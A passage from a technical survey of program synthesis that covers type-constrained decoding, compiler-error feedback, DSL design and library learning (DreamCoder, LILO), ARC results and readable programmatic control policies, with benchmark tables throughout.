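| | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 6% | 11% | 51% |
| | StarCoder2 7B | 2% | 10% | 45% |
| | CodeLlama Python 7B | 12% | 21% | 61% |
| GitHub files | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 22% | 36% | 49% |
| | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 19% | 31% | 42% |
| | StarCoder2 7B | 16% | 30% | 41% |
| | CodeLlama Python 7B | 20% | 34% | 47% |

The first test favours AdapTrack because the researchers chose functions whose old names mislead the model. The GitHub files are a fairer test, and backtracking still added 11 to 14 points there.

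On HumanEval and MBPP, with a repaired version of Mündler and colleagues' TypeScript checker, AdapTrack's first answers were correct more often than those from plain blocking in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.6 to 5 points. In two of the eight, though, the model did better without constraints. Backtracking can't recover a correct program that the checker rejects.

*Cross-Dialect Generalization Without Retraining* (2026) gives a small example of what happens without backtracking. It compared blocking with generating whole programs and discarding the invalid ones, using ten prompts for MLIR, a framework for the intermediate languages that compilers use. Blocking gave a program that parsed on only 20% of the prompts and was about 44 times slower. In the other runs, the model reached its token limit before it completed a program. Often it had started a name that didn't match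 any name in scope, and then had to continue with very unlikely tokens.

### When the checker rejects valid programs

Biagiola and colleagues tested Mündler and colleagues' TypeScript checker on every program the models wrote, with the same six models, three temperatures and ten runs per setting. They used all 159 HumanEval problems and, for the weakest and strongest models, 390 MBPP problems. Both methods had a limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds per program. The table shows the HumanEval results at temperature 0.1.

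| Model | Passes tests, unconstrained | Passes tests, constrained | Compiles, unconstrained | Compiles, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |

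Unconstrained programs passed more tests in all 24 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. Programs from the strongest models also compiled less often under constraints. Most of the constrained programs that failed to compile were unfinished. At this temperature, the token limit stopped 2–4% of constrained HumanEval programs and the time limit another 1–4%, while almost no unconstrained programs reached either limit. The checker also crashed on some programs.

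The main cause is that the checker is incomplete, meaning it rejects some valid programs. In one HumanEval problem, the model has to count the even and odd palindromes up to n. Without constraints, Gemma 2 2B wrote a main function that calls `isPalindrome(i)`, which it defined further down. TypeScript allows this, but the checker doesn't support forward references. With constraints, the model wrote `is` and could continue only with a name that already existed, so it wrote `isNaN`, the built-in test for not-a-number values. It then defined a helper called `isN` that it never called. The resulting program compiled but was incorrect. On other problems, being forced into `isNaN` made the model repeat itself until it reached a limit.

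The `matrix_power` error arose in the same way: after a legal beginning, the likely ending was blocked. But `matrix_rank` really was unavailable, while `isPalindrome` was a correct choice.

The checker rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 unconstrained programs by Gemma 2 2B that compiled. Biagiola and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to its own programs. At temperature 0.1, constrained programs were significantly less likely than unconstrained ones on 22% of tasks, and more likely on 2%. On tasks that Gemma 2 2B solved both with and without constraints, the likelihoods were practically the same. This fits the explanation that the checker harms results by pushing the model away from its usual solutions.

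Mündler and colleagues reported gains with the same checker because they used it only to replace programs that had failed to compile. For Qwen2.5 on HumanEval, they replaced 17 of 636 programs (under 3%), and the share of correct programs rose by 2.2 points. When the checker controlled all of the output, that share fell by 10 points.

Mündler and colleagues' procedure imitates a checker for the whole of TypeScript, as they intended. A complete checker would never interfere with a program that compiles, so keeping those programs unchanged gives the same result. Their experiment therefore estimated what a complete checker might achieve, while Biagiola and colleagues measured the existing one.

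### Training the model to suit the checker

One remedy for a model that often writes programs the checker rejects is to train it to write valid ones. Biagiola and colleagues did this for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B with reinforcement learning. A program earned a reward of 1 if the checker accepted it and 0 otherwise, whether or not it solved the task. They trained on the problems for which the checker had accepted fewer than a tenth of the model's programs. These made up about a quarter of each benchmark. The table shows the share of programs that passed the tests before and after training.

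| Benchmark | Model | Unconstrained, before | Unconstrained, after | Constrained, before | Constrained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.8% | 32.0% | 32.1% |
| | Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 82.0% | 72.3% | 77.6% |
| MBPP | Gemma 2 2B | 50.4% | 48.5% | 44.9% | 46.6% |
| | Qwen2.5 32B | 79.5% | 80.1% | 70.1% | 76.3% |

Training raised the share of unconstrained HumanEval programs that the checker accepted from 72% to 92%. Fewer runs reached the token or time limit. Qwen2.5 recovered about half of the loss the checker had caused on HumanEval and two thirds on MBPP.

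Gemma's constrained and unconstrained scores became equal on HumanEval, but only because its unconstrained output got worse. Biagiola and colleagues attribute this decline to the reward, which favours programs that type-check even if they are wrong. The trained model with constraints scored below the original model without them in all four rows. The tests included the problems used for training, so the gains on new problems could be smaller.

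### Completing the checker

A complete checker for all of TypeScript would be a huge undertaking, so Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a simple configuration file format whose grammar is small enough to enforce completely. They adapted 100 tasks in which a model writes a document from a description, and counted a document as correct if it matched the reference exactly. Then they removed features from the grammar one at a time.

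| Checker | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No dotted keys, such as `a.b = 1` | 48.8% | 41.3% | 63.0% |
| No optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| No space before `=` | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

In relative terms, the complete grammar raised correctness by 54% for the smallest model and 2.5% for the middle one, and made no difference for the largest. Models that made more mistakes without the grammar gained more from it. About 41% of Gemma's documents were invalid, compared with 10% of Qwen2.5's, and the largest model made almost no errors apart from runs that timed out. The grammar also couldn't prevent most of Qwen2.5's errors. Of its 102 invalid documents in 1,000, 66 defined the same key twice, which a grammar of this kind can't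 detect.

The most surprising result is in the last row, where the grammar bans the space before the equals sign, so `name = 1` must be written as `name= 1`. The grammar still accepts an equivalent of every document, yet the largest model's score fell by 97%, and 86.5% of its runs reached the time limit. Banning comments, a much larger part of the language, did no harm.

A designer who has to leave something out of a checker should therefore consider what the model usually writes as well as what the language can express. Comments could probably be left out because the models rarely needed them for these tasks, whereas the models habitually put a space before `=` on nearly every line. By this measure, forward references are a serious omission from the TypeScript checker.

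### Reading the compiler's errors and trying again

The usual alternative to blocking is to let the model write freely, compile the program, and show the model any error messages so it can try again. This uses the real compiler, so it doesn't reject valid programs, and it works with models available only through an API.

It also lets the model change earlier code. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in Rust, a language with strict rules about which parts of a program can use a value at the same time. In line 2, the model makes `tag` refer to the first part of a message. Line 3 deletes that part of the message, and line 4 uses `tag`. Rust forbids this, and the natural repair is to make `tag` a copy in line 2. A constrained decoder can only block the dot after `tag` in line 4, which would push the model to invent another name that begins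 with `tag`.

Part of the team behind the TypeScript checker built a system that shows a model compiler errors while the model is still writing code. The system completes the unfinished program with placeholders that fit any type and runs the ordinary Rust compiler on it. If the compiler finds an error, the system stops the model, shows it the partial program and the error message, and lets it start again. The system ignores errors that later code could still fix, such as a call to a function that does not exist yet.

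The software may let the model continue a program that can no longer be made valid, but the researchers designed it never to reject one that the model could still finish. They proved this in Lean for a small core of Rust and argue for it informally for the full language. The software can miss some errors because the ordinary compiler catches them at the end. The TypeScript checker has to guarantee that finished programs are valid, so it may instead reject programs that the model could still finish.

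In one experiment, seven models tried to translate 20 C libraries to Rust, with up to 20 rounds of feedback. The table shows the share of programs that passed the tests.

| Model | No feedback | Errors after each attempt | Errors during writing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32% | 61% | 62% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 36% | 61% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24% | 50% | 52% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 24% | 40% | 54% |
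| GLM 5.2 | 25% | 51% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 23% | 55% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 8% | 30% | 33% |

Ordinary compiler feedback roughly doubled the score of most models, a far larger effect than token blocking had in any of the TypeScript experiments. Part of the reason is that the tasks left more room for improvement, since even Opus 4.8 failed to compile on about half of its first attempts. Some of the gain also comes from having more attempts, but how much is unknown because the experiment had no condition in which models retried without seeing the errors.

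Feedback during writing helped the strongest models little but saved time for those that needed many rounds. Across the study's two tasks, it added an average of 135 seconds to generation, compared with 233 seconds for feedback after each attempt. Its messages also contained fewer errors, an average of 5.5 instead of 13.8, because the model had less time to build on its first mistake. No one has built a constrained decoder for Rust, so the experiment couldn't compare feedback with constrained decoding directly.

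Feedback also helps with languages that a model has rarely seen. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 56 exercises in Idris, a functional language with a very strict type system. The model solved 22 on the first attempt. Access to the language's reference manual raised this to 34, and up to 20 rounds of feedback from compiler errors and failed tests raised it to 54. On the harder exercises, most rounds went to fixing compiler errors, and programs needed few further rounds once they compiled. The score of 54 is a best case, though, because the model also saw the tests it failed.

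Weaker models benefit less reliably. In Mündler and colleagues' repair task, Qwen2.5 32B left 36 of the 292 HumanEval programs broken, while Gemma 2 2B left 194. Adding type constraints reduced these numbers to 13 and 103, so type constraints and error messages can work together.

Some small models gain a lot from access to a compiler. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) gave 16 models of 135 million to 70 billion parameters a C compiler and up to five attempts on each of 699 tasks. The share of programs that compiled rose by between 5 and 79 points, and the gain did not depend on model size. But the researchers didn't run any tests on the programs. They only measured how closely each program resembled a reference solution, and that resemblance hardly changed.

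When valid programs are easy to write, a model has to learn from running them. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested coding agents on four deliberately strange languages. One was Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, each a single character. Its only syntax rule is that brackets must match, so a syntax checker would almost never reject a program. The agents could run their programs as often as they liked. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the tasks across the four languages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87%, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 25% and Kimi K2.5 solved 11%. In a separate test on Brainfuck and another of the languages, allowing more runs improved Opus's results but left Haiku's near zero.

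The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. These programs had reusable functions for steps such as arithmetic, so the agents had in effect built a small language on top of Brainfuck. When forbidden to do this, Opus solved 27 of 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79.

### When each approach pays

A complete checker that blocks invalid programs can raise a model's accuracy by at most the share of its programs that are invalid. On HumanEval, 2.4% of the programs Gemma 2 27B wrote without constraints failed to compile, so even a perfect type checker could have added at most 2.4 percentage points. In the TOML tests, the limit for Gemma 2 2B was 41 points, and the complete grammar added 17.

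Blocking with a complete checker is therefore most useful for small models, and for data formats and DSLs that a model hasn't learned well. The toy language is an ideal case because its two-line grammar is an exact checker and takes almost no compute to run. The checker can also track names in such languages. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes a system that adds each new declaration to the grammar as the model writes. The system eliminated references to undefined names in SQL and two specialised languages, with models of 0.6 to 236 billion parameters.

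If the checker is incomplete, it is safer to use it only after an unconstrained program has failed to compile. Its gaps can be hard to notice. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) used library documentation to build grammars that stop a model from inventing functions and parameters. On one benchmark, this reduced such inventions where asking the model to repair its code had not. But the share of correct programs sometimes fell, because the documentation left out features that the libraries have.

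Discarding invalid programs and sampling again needs only a compiler, and it preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid programs. If a fraction V of the model's programs compile, getting a valid one takes 1/V attempts on average. That is barely more than one when 98% compile, but about six for CodeT5 on SuFu, where 83% failed. Backtracking as in AdapTrack is a substitute when generating whole programs repeatedly takes too much compute, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

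For strong models writing in a general-purpose language, compiling and retrying is the best-supported choice. Complete checkers for such languages don't exist, many repairs require changes to earlier code, and these models can usually make use of the error messages.

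## What if the right program cannot be written in the language?

Blocking, discarding and retrying can lead to a correct program only if the language contains one. Suppose the task is to double every element of a list, so that [3, 1, 2] becomes [6, 2, 4]. The toy language has no program for this at any depth. Every list program is either `x` or one of `sort`, `reverse` and `take` applied to a smaller list program. `sort` and `reverse` only rearrange elements and `take` only drops some, so by induction the output contains only numbers from the input, and 6 isn't in [3, 1, 2]. A search would run until its time limit, no matter how good the network guiding it is.

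### What a new primitive costs

The designer could add either of these primitives:

```
double : list → list
map    : (int → int) → list → list
```

`double` does only this one job. `map` applies any function to every element, and the solution becomes `map (λy. add y y) x`, where `λy. add y y` is the function that takes a number y and returns y + y. (The earlier version of `map` accepted only functions such as `add 1`, which add the same number to every element and so can't double them.)

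To count the programs, assume that the body of a function can be any integer expression, that it may use `y` as well as `x`, and that the λ doesn't count as a level of the tree. Programs with different text count as different even if they always give the same output. With B for the number of possible bodies, the rule for list programs gains one term:

```
L′ = 1 + 2L + I·L + B·L
```

Up to depth 2 there are 8 list programs, 8 integer programs and 14 bodies (`0`, `1`, `y`, `head x`, `sum x` and nine additions). Up to depth 3 there are therefore 1 + 16 + 64 + 112 = 193 list programs, compared with 51 in the original language.

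| Maximum depth | Original language | With `double` | With `map` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 51 | 67 | 193 |
| 4 | 3,979 | 5,428 | 58,480 |
| 5 | about 23 million | about 34 million | about 3.3 billion |

`double x` is one of six programs up to depth 2, while the solution with `map` is one of 193 up to depth 3. But `map` can also triple every element, which `double` can't, and it lets the language compute the length of a list, with `sum (map (λy. 1) x)`. A general primitive therefore solves more tasks than a specialised one, but it makes every solution slower to find.

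Bober-Irizar and Banerjee distinguish three ways for a search to fail. The language may not contain the solution, the search may run out of time before reaching it, or the search may find a program that fits the examples but fails on new inputs. Searching through random Python programs would never fail in the first way but would constantly fail in the other two, for instance by returning programs that just store the example answers. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) write in *LILO* that designing a DSL takes a lot of expert work because the designer has to anticipate which patterns the tasks will share.

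### Growing the language

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, automate part of this work. Their system starts with a small typed language and usually one or two hundred tasks, and it repeats three phases:

1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, in the order of a neural network's predicted probabilities, and keeps up to five per task.
2. It looks for code that the solutions have in common and adds it to the language as new primitives, if this makes the solutions and the language shorter overall.
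3. It retrains the network, half on the solved tasks and half on invented ones. To invent a task, it draws a random program from the current language and runs it on inputs from the real tasks. It then searches for the most probable program with the same outputs and trains the network to predict that one. If the random program was `sort (sort x)`, the network would learn to predict `sort x`.

Search time is roughly the number of likely choices at each step, raised to the power of the program's size. New primitives make programs smaller but add choices, and the network cuts the number of likely choices back down.

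For an example of the second phase, suppose the language has recursion, a test for empty lists, `cons` (which puts an element at the front of a list) and `tail` (everything after the first element). The system has solved two tasks, doubling every element and subtracting 1 from every element:

```
double xs    = if (empty xs) []
                  (cons (add (head xs) (head xs)) (double (tail xs)))
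decrement xs = if (empty xs) []
                  (cons (sub (head xs) 1) (decrement (tail xs)))
```

The two programs don't yet share a reusable piece, because one uses `head xs` twice and the other once. DreamCoder therefore considers other ways to write each program. It can rewrite `add (head xs) (head xs)` as `(λy. add y y) (head xs)`, and `sub (head xs) 1` as `(λy. sub y 1) (head xs)`. Now the programs differ only in the function they apply to `head xs`, and turning that function into an argument f gives a new primitive:

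```
map f xs = if (empty xs) [] (cons (f (head xs)) (map f (tail xs)))
```

A simple test of whether `map` is worth adding is to count every name and constant as one unit and compare the totals. The original programs have 13 and 12 units, or 25 together. The definition of `map` has 12, and `map (λy. add y y) xs` and `map (λy. sub y 1) xs` have 5 each, for a total of 22. If the system had solved only the doubling task, adding `map` would have raised the total from 13 to 17, so the system would not have added it.

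In the real version of this example, there are about 10^14 ways to rewrite the programs. Ellis and colleagues store them in a data structure with about a million nodes, where versions share their common parts. Building it takes minutes, while listing every version separately would take centuries.

DreamCoder's programs are typed, so the next search can put `map` into typed holes like any other primitive. Library learning therefore preserves the type guarantees. But each new primitive only abbreviates code that the language already allowed. If DreamCoder started from the toy language, it could never learn to double a list, so the designer still has to provide a starting language that contains the solutions.

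### What DreamCoder learned

| Domain | Tasks | Solved after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Text editing | 108 competition problems | 79.6%, up from 3.7% before learning |
| Drawing pictures with a pen | 160, half of them for testing | nearly 100% |
| Building block towers | 107, half of them for testing | nearly 100% |
| Physical laws and identities | 60 | 93% |
| Basic list functions, starting from recursion | 20 | 100% |

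CVC4, the best system in the text-editing competition, solved 82.4% of the problems with an hour and eight processors for each. DreamCoder solved 84.3% with the same resources, using a single learned library for all the problems, while the competition supplied a handmade library for each.

In list processing, DreamCoder first learned `filter`, then used it to define the maximum of a list, then the nth largest element, and finally a sorting program with five function calls. That program has 32 calls when written in the original primitives, and a brute-force search for it would take more than 10^72 years. Learning a domain typically took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. The list functions in the last row of the table took about a year of total processor time.

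Ellis and colleagues also tested versions of DreamCoder that lacked either the network or library learning. The full system solved the most test tasks in every domain. For drawings and towers, both parts were needed to solve more than 60% of the tasks, and no rival method exceeded that figure either.

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee adapted DreamCoder to ARC, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. They wrote a typed language called PeARL, with 77 primitives and separate types for grids, colours, sizes, positions and counts. For example, the PeARL program `filterCol x (topCol x)` removes every colour except the most common one. With two minutes per puzzle, DreamCoder's neural network nearly doubled the number of puzzles solved, while learned primitives added only a few.

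One likely reason is that PeARL already had powerful primitives, which left little for compression to find. Performance also sometimes fell in later rounds. The new primitives appeared in many solutions, so the system gave them high probabilities and used them where simpler ones would have worked. The solutions became longer, and more of them fitted the examples but failed on the test grid.

### Typed languages and Python on ARC

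ARC has 400 public training puzzles and 400 harder evaluation puzzles. With an hour of processor time per puzzle, PeARL's search tried 3.1 billion programs and solved 70 of the training puzzles and 18 of the evaluation puzzles. Icecuber, the handwritten solver with 142 grid functions, solved 209 training puzzles and 160 evaluation puzzles without any machine learning. But its developer built the language from handmade solutions to 100 of the evaluation puzzles, so its evaluation score overstates how well it would do on new puzzles.

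Some failures came from the language. PeARL programs see one grid at a time, so they can't copy a pattern from an example's output into the answer. In other cases the search worked around a missing primitive. For example, PeARL has no primitive for the outline of a shape, but one solution drew a border around the shape twice and kept the part that overlapped the original image.

Language models were poor at writing in such languages at first. Michael Hodel's DSL, the most widely used typed DSL for ARC, has 160 primitives. CodeIt, a system that trains a language model on its own attempts in this DSL, solved 14.8% of the evaluation puzzles, according to *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025). Narcissus reached 40% by searching near a model's proposals.

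Other researchers dropped the DSL. SOAR, the system in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, has open models write Python. It gives each model 6,000 attempts per puzzle, half of them new programs and half corrections of earlier ones. It then trains the model on its own attempts, including the failures, because a wrong program is a correct solution to a different puzzle, the one whose outputs it produces. DreamCoder's invented tasks work in a similar way. The table shows the share of evaluation puzzles solved.

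| Model | One attempt | 6,000 attempts | 6,000 attempts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 1.0% | 14.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 1.5% | 25.3% | 44.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.5% | 26.3% | 45.5% |

The final rounds of training used the examples from the evaluation puzzles, but not their answers. Pooling the programs of all five models in the study raised the score to 52% without a handmade language, compared with Icecuber's 40% on the same puzzles. Reasoning models of the time did well in a single attempt, with o3-mini scoring 33% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 38%.

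Python can express any computable function, but using it means giving up the typed search space, so the system discovers a type error only when it runs the program. SOAR chooses its final answer by running all the candidate programs on the test grid and taking a vote, with more weight for programs that fit more of the examples. For 57% of the puzzles, at least one program in the pool produced the right grid, but the vote picked the right answer for only 52%.

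By late 2026, the strongest models could write programs in a rare DSL too. For *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) needed correct programs in Hodel's DSL for 392 evaluation puzzles. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro five solved examples from other puzzles and sampled five programs for each new one. At least one program was correct for 361 puzzles (92%). This isn't a fair benchmark score, because the researchers knew the answers and could pick the programs that worked, and the puzzles have been public since 2019. But it shows that Hodel's DSL can express solutions to nearly all of these puzzles, so earlier systems scored low mostly because their search failed to find the programs.

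Many well-typed programs in this DSL fail when run. LeGris and colleagues generated all 16.7 million well-typed programs that differ from one of the 400 handwritten solutions by a single edit. Only 56.6% produced valid grids on all of their puzzle's inputs. The rest crashed, ran too long or exceeded a size limit.

LeGris and colleagues describe the best models as close to the ceiling on the original puzzles. Scores have also risen quickly on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025. ARC Prize's competition that year limited entrants to about $0.20 of computing per puzzle, and the winner scored 24%. The leaderboard on There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2* page lists GPT-5.5, using step-by-step reasoning, at 85% in April 2026. A model that produces a grid by reasoning needs no DSL, but it leaves no program to run on other grids.

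Programs have become useful again in ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with interactive games. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, an agent called Tycho scored 100% on the public demonstration games in July 2026 for $2,986. Tycho can have a program written to simulate the game, test it for errors and use it to plan.

### Choosing and naming new functions

Compression favours functions that shorten the solutions found so far, which are not always the functions a programmer would choose. In a drawing example from *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (Wong, Ellis and colleagues, 2021), DreamCoder may take a program for a large hexagon and extract a function that draws a polygon with any number of sides, each 3 units long. A programmer would make the length an argument too, but that more general function may shorten the current solutions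 less.

Wong and colleagues give the system descriptions of the training tasks, such as "large six gon", and it favours functions that correspond to words. A function for polygons of any size fits the word "gon" wherever it appears. With these descriptions, the system learned better libraries and solved more tasks in three domains, even when the new tasks came without descriptions.

LILO, the system by Grand and colleagues, uses a language model, alongside an ordinary search, to propose programs from the task descriptions. It parses, type-checks and runs each of the model's proposals. A separate algorithm, Stitch, then finds code that the programs share. Stitch is at least a thousand times faster than DreamCoder's compression, so LILO can rebuild its whole library in every round and drop functions that proved useless.

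Stitch gives its functions names like `fn_42`. Grand and colleagues found that the language model solved fewer tasks with a library of these functions than without one, probably because it couldn't tell from the names what the functions do. So LILO also has a language model write a name and a short description for each function, based on examples of its use. In a text-editing domain, Stitch extracted the pattern "a or e or i or o or u", which the model named `vowel_regex`. A consonant could then be defined in later functions as anything that doesn't match this pattern. Without the language model, a search would have had to find the five letters among 26^5 (about 12 million) combinations.

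LILO solved more tasks than a version of DreamCoder that also used descriptions in all three domains Grand and colleagues tested. The names it gives functions make its library much easier to read than DreamCoder's, which requires knowledge of λ notation. But the type checker checks only the functions and nothing checks the names, so a wrong name would mislead readers while leaving every program valid.

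Narcissus applies a similar idea within a single task. When a fragment of at least two nodes appears at least twice in the language model's proposals, Narcissus adds it to the grammar as a new rule with the type of its top node. A fragment may contain typed holes, which the search fills as usual.

None of these methods helps if the programs have no common structure. *REFACTOR-VLA* (2026) describes library learning on typed programs for a robot arm. The method found three reusable patterns in the instructions, the most valuable of which was "pick up X and place it in the basket", but it found none in the arm's movements at any of the five thresholds the researchers tried.

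### Learning the language by gradient descent

*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no hand-written primitives. Its system, the Neural Language Interpreter, has two networks. One reads input-output examples and writes a program as a sequence of tokens that have no meaning at first. The other, the interpreter, applies one token at a time to change the input. Both networks learn together from examples alone, and a token's meaning is whatever effect the interpreter learns to give it.

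Ordinary training relies on measuring how small changes affect the error, so it can't handle a hard choice between tokens. Each position in the program therefore holds a weighted blend of all the tokens. The researchers gradually sharpen these blends during training until nearly all the weight falls on one token.

The same method replaces the search. Given a new task, the first network predicts a program. The software then runs the blended program on the examples, measures the error, calculates which small changes to the blends would reduce it, makes those changes, and repeats. It does this from several starting points at once.

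In one experiment, the system was trained on lists shifted left by one to five places. It learned to use token 231 for a shift of one place and token 476 for a shift of two. For a shift of eight places, which was not in its training data, it output `231 231 231 231 476 476`, which is four shifts of one place and two shifts of two.

| Training tasks | New tasks | Network given the examples directly | Neural Language Interpreter, first guess | With gradient search |
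|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts of 1–5 places | Shifts of 6–10 | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Shifts of 7–9 places | Shifts of 1–3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Single operations | Two operations combined | 13% | 17% | 91% |

Almost all of the gains came from the search. These tasks are very simple, but the system was also competitive with a method trained on the actual programs when both were tested on tasks from DeepCoder's language. It handled longer programs and new combinations of operations better than an earlier method without separate tokens, but the earlier method did better on tasks that needed new operations.

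The learned language has no types, but every program is valid because the interpreter accepts any sequence of tokens. The language is much less expressive than most handmade DSLs. A token can't take an argument, so the system would need a separate token or sequence for each number it might add, and programs can't branch. The search is slow, and Macfarlane and colleagues expect that harder tasks will need a more efficient one.

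People can understand these programs only by experiment. Someone has to run token 231 on many lists to learn that it shifts their elements by one place, and because a neural network executes the token, no definition guarantees that it will do the same to the next list. The printed tokens are also not quite the program that ran. Macfarlane and colleagues execute the final blends without rounding them to single tokens, because rounding could change the result.

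## What can people learn by reading a synthesised program?

Handwritten primitives have definitions that people can look up, unlike the tokens of the Neural Language Interpreter. Researchers often call programs made of these primitives transparent or interpretable, which can mean that people can understand a program, predict its output or edit it. Someone reading `take 1 (sort x)` can see that it sorts the list and keeps the first element, and can predict without running it that [3, 1, 2] gives [1]. They can also replace `1` with `add 1 1` to get the two smallest elements.

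Being able to do one of these doesn't mean being able to do the others. A reader may understand every operation in a program that drives a car and still not know whether the car will stay on the road, since that also depends on the car and the road.

Reading a synthesised program doesn't make the network that chose it any easier to understand. If the network gives `sort` a probability of 0.30 and `reverse` 0.05, a reader can see those numbers but not why the network assigned them. The reader also can't tell from the finished program which better programs the search never tried because the network ranked them low.

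Most of the evidence on readability comes from control policies, which are rules that choose an agent's action based on what it observes. In reinforcement learning, a policy is usually a neural network, and it improves by trial and error, with rewards for good results.

### A program that drives

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) looked for readable policies for TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Programs in their typed language work on numbers and histories of sensor readings. A program can pick one reading from a history or add up the last five, but the type system rejects a program that asks for, say, the seventh reading in a history of six. They limited the search to PID controllers and conditions that switch between them. A PID controller is a standard engineering formula that computes a correction from the current error, the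 sum of recent errors and the latest change.

The search imitates a neural network:

1. The researchers train a network to drive and record what it does during a lap.
2. The software enumerates program templates, shortest first, and looks for the constants that make each one behave most like the network. It keeps the resulting program that earns the highest reward.
3. This program drives a lap and gets into situations that the network never met, such as heading for a wall. The software records what the network would have done there and adds it to the examples.
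4. The software searches among similar programs for a closer imitation, and returns to step 3 until the reward stops improving.

Without the extra examples from step 3, the search found no program that could finish a race within 12 hours. This is the acceleration policy it found for Aalborg, the harder of two tracks, in simpler notation:

```
target = 0.44   if −0.001 < position < 0.001
         0.40   otherwise

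acceleration = 3.97 × (target − rpm)
             + 0.01 × (sum of target − rpm over the last five readings)
             + 48.79 × (previous rpm − rpm)
```

Here `rpm` is the engine speed and `position` is the distance from the centre line, on a scale from −1 to 1. The program uses only these two of the 29 available sensors. It moves the engine speed towards a target, which is slightly higher when the car is on the centre line. A reader can also predict single actions by hand. If the engine speed has been steady at 0.42, the output is about 0.08 on the centre line and −0.08 elsewhere. If the engine speed has just risen by 0.01, the last term subtracts 0.49, so even a small change in speed outweighs the distance from the target.

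Readers can't tell from the program why it uses the number 48.79, which the software chose to match the network. The importance of the condition is also hard to see, because it holds in only 0.1% of the sensor's range. When the researchers allowed no conditions, the best program for Aalborg was six seconds per lap slower, though on the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, the difference was 0.04 seconds.

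The program was 13% slower than the network on CG-Speedway-1 and 45% slower on Aalborg, but it steered much more smoothly and coped better with faults. When the two sensors it depends on failed half the time, it drove 1,976 metres on CG-Speedway-1 before crashing, while the network drove 21 metres. Since the program drives so differently from the network, it is a poor explanation of the network's behaviour.

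### A short controller that is hard to read

*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* also imitates a neural controller, but it improves a program through a series of typed edits. At each step, the software picks a place in the syntax tree and tries every replacement of the right type up to four levels deep. A replacement can include the old expression, which counts as a single level, so an edit can wrap existing code in new code as well as remove it. Repeated edits can therefore produce programs much larger than a single search could reach.

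The task was to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. After four rounds, the search had found a short program that did this almost as well as the network:

```
torque = x1 × cos(exp(sign(x3 − 1 + exp(x2)²)))
```

Every operation is familiar, but the program makes little sense at first sight. It becomes clearer after some arithmetic. Leaving aside the borderline case of 0, `sign` returns 1 or −1, so everything after `x1 ×` comes to either −0.91 or 0.93. If x1 is the cosine of the angle from upright, x2 is the sine and x3 is the speed, the program is equivalent to

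```
torque = −0.91 × cos(angle)   if speed + exp(2 × sin(angle)) > 1
          0.93 × cos(angle)   if speed + exp(2 × sin(angle)) < 1
```

Near the top, the cosine is close to 1, and the rule pushes against the way the pendulum is leaning or moving. Near the bottom, the cosine is close to −1, so the same rule pushes with the swing and makes the pendulum go higher.

This explanation depends on knowing what the inputs mean. The researchers list the sine before the cosine, but their handwritten controller makes sense only if the cosine comes first, so they probably swapped the labels. With the labels as printed, the program would barely push near the top.

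By round 56, the search had produced a 121-token program that imitated the network more closely. This program controlled the pendulum only slightly better and was far harder to read. The search rewards similarity to the network but not brevity, so someone who wants a readable program has to stop it early or add a preference for short programs. Verma and colleagues added such a preference by keeping the program with fewer conditions when two had lap times within a second of each other.

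### Do programs handle new situations better?

A program that captures the general idea of a task should also work in situations that were not part of the search. Verma and colleagues' driving program finished all four tracks it had never seen, while the network crashed on each of them.

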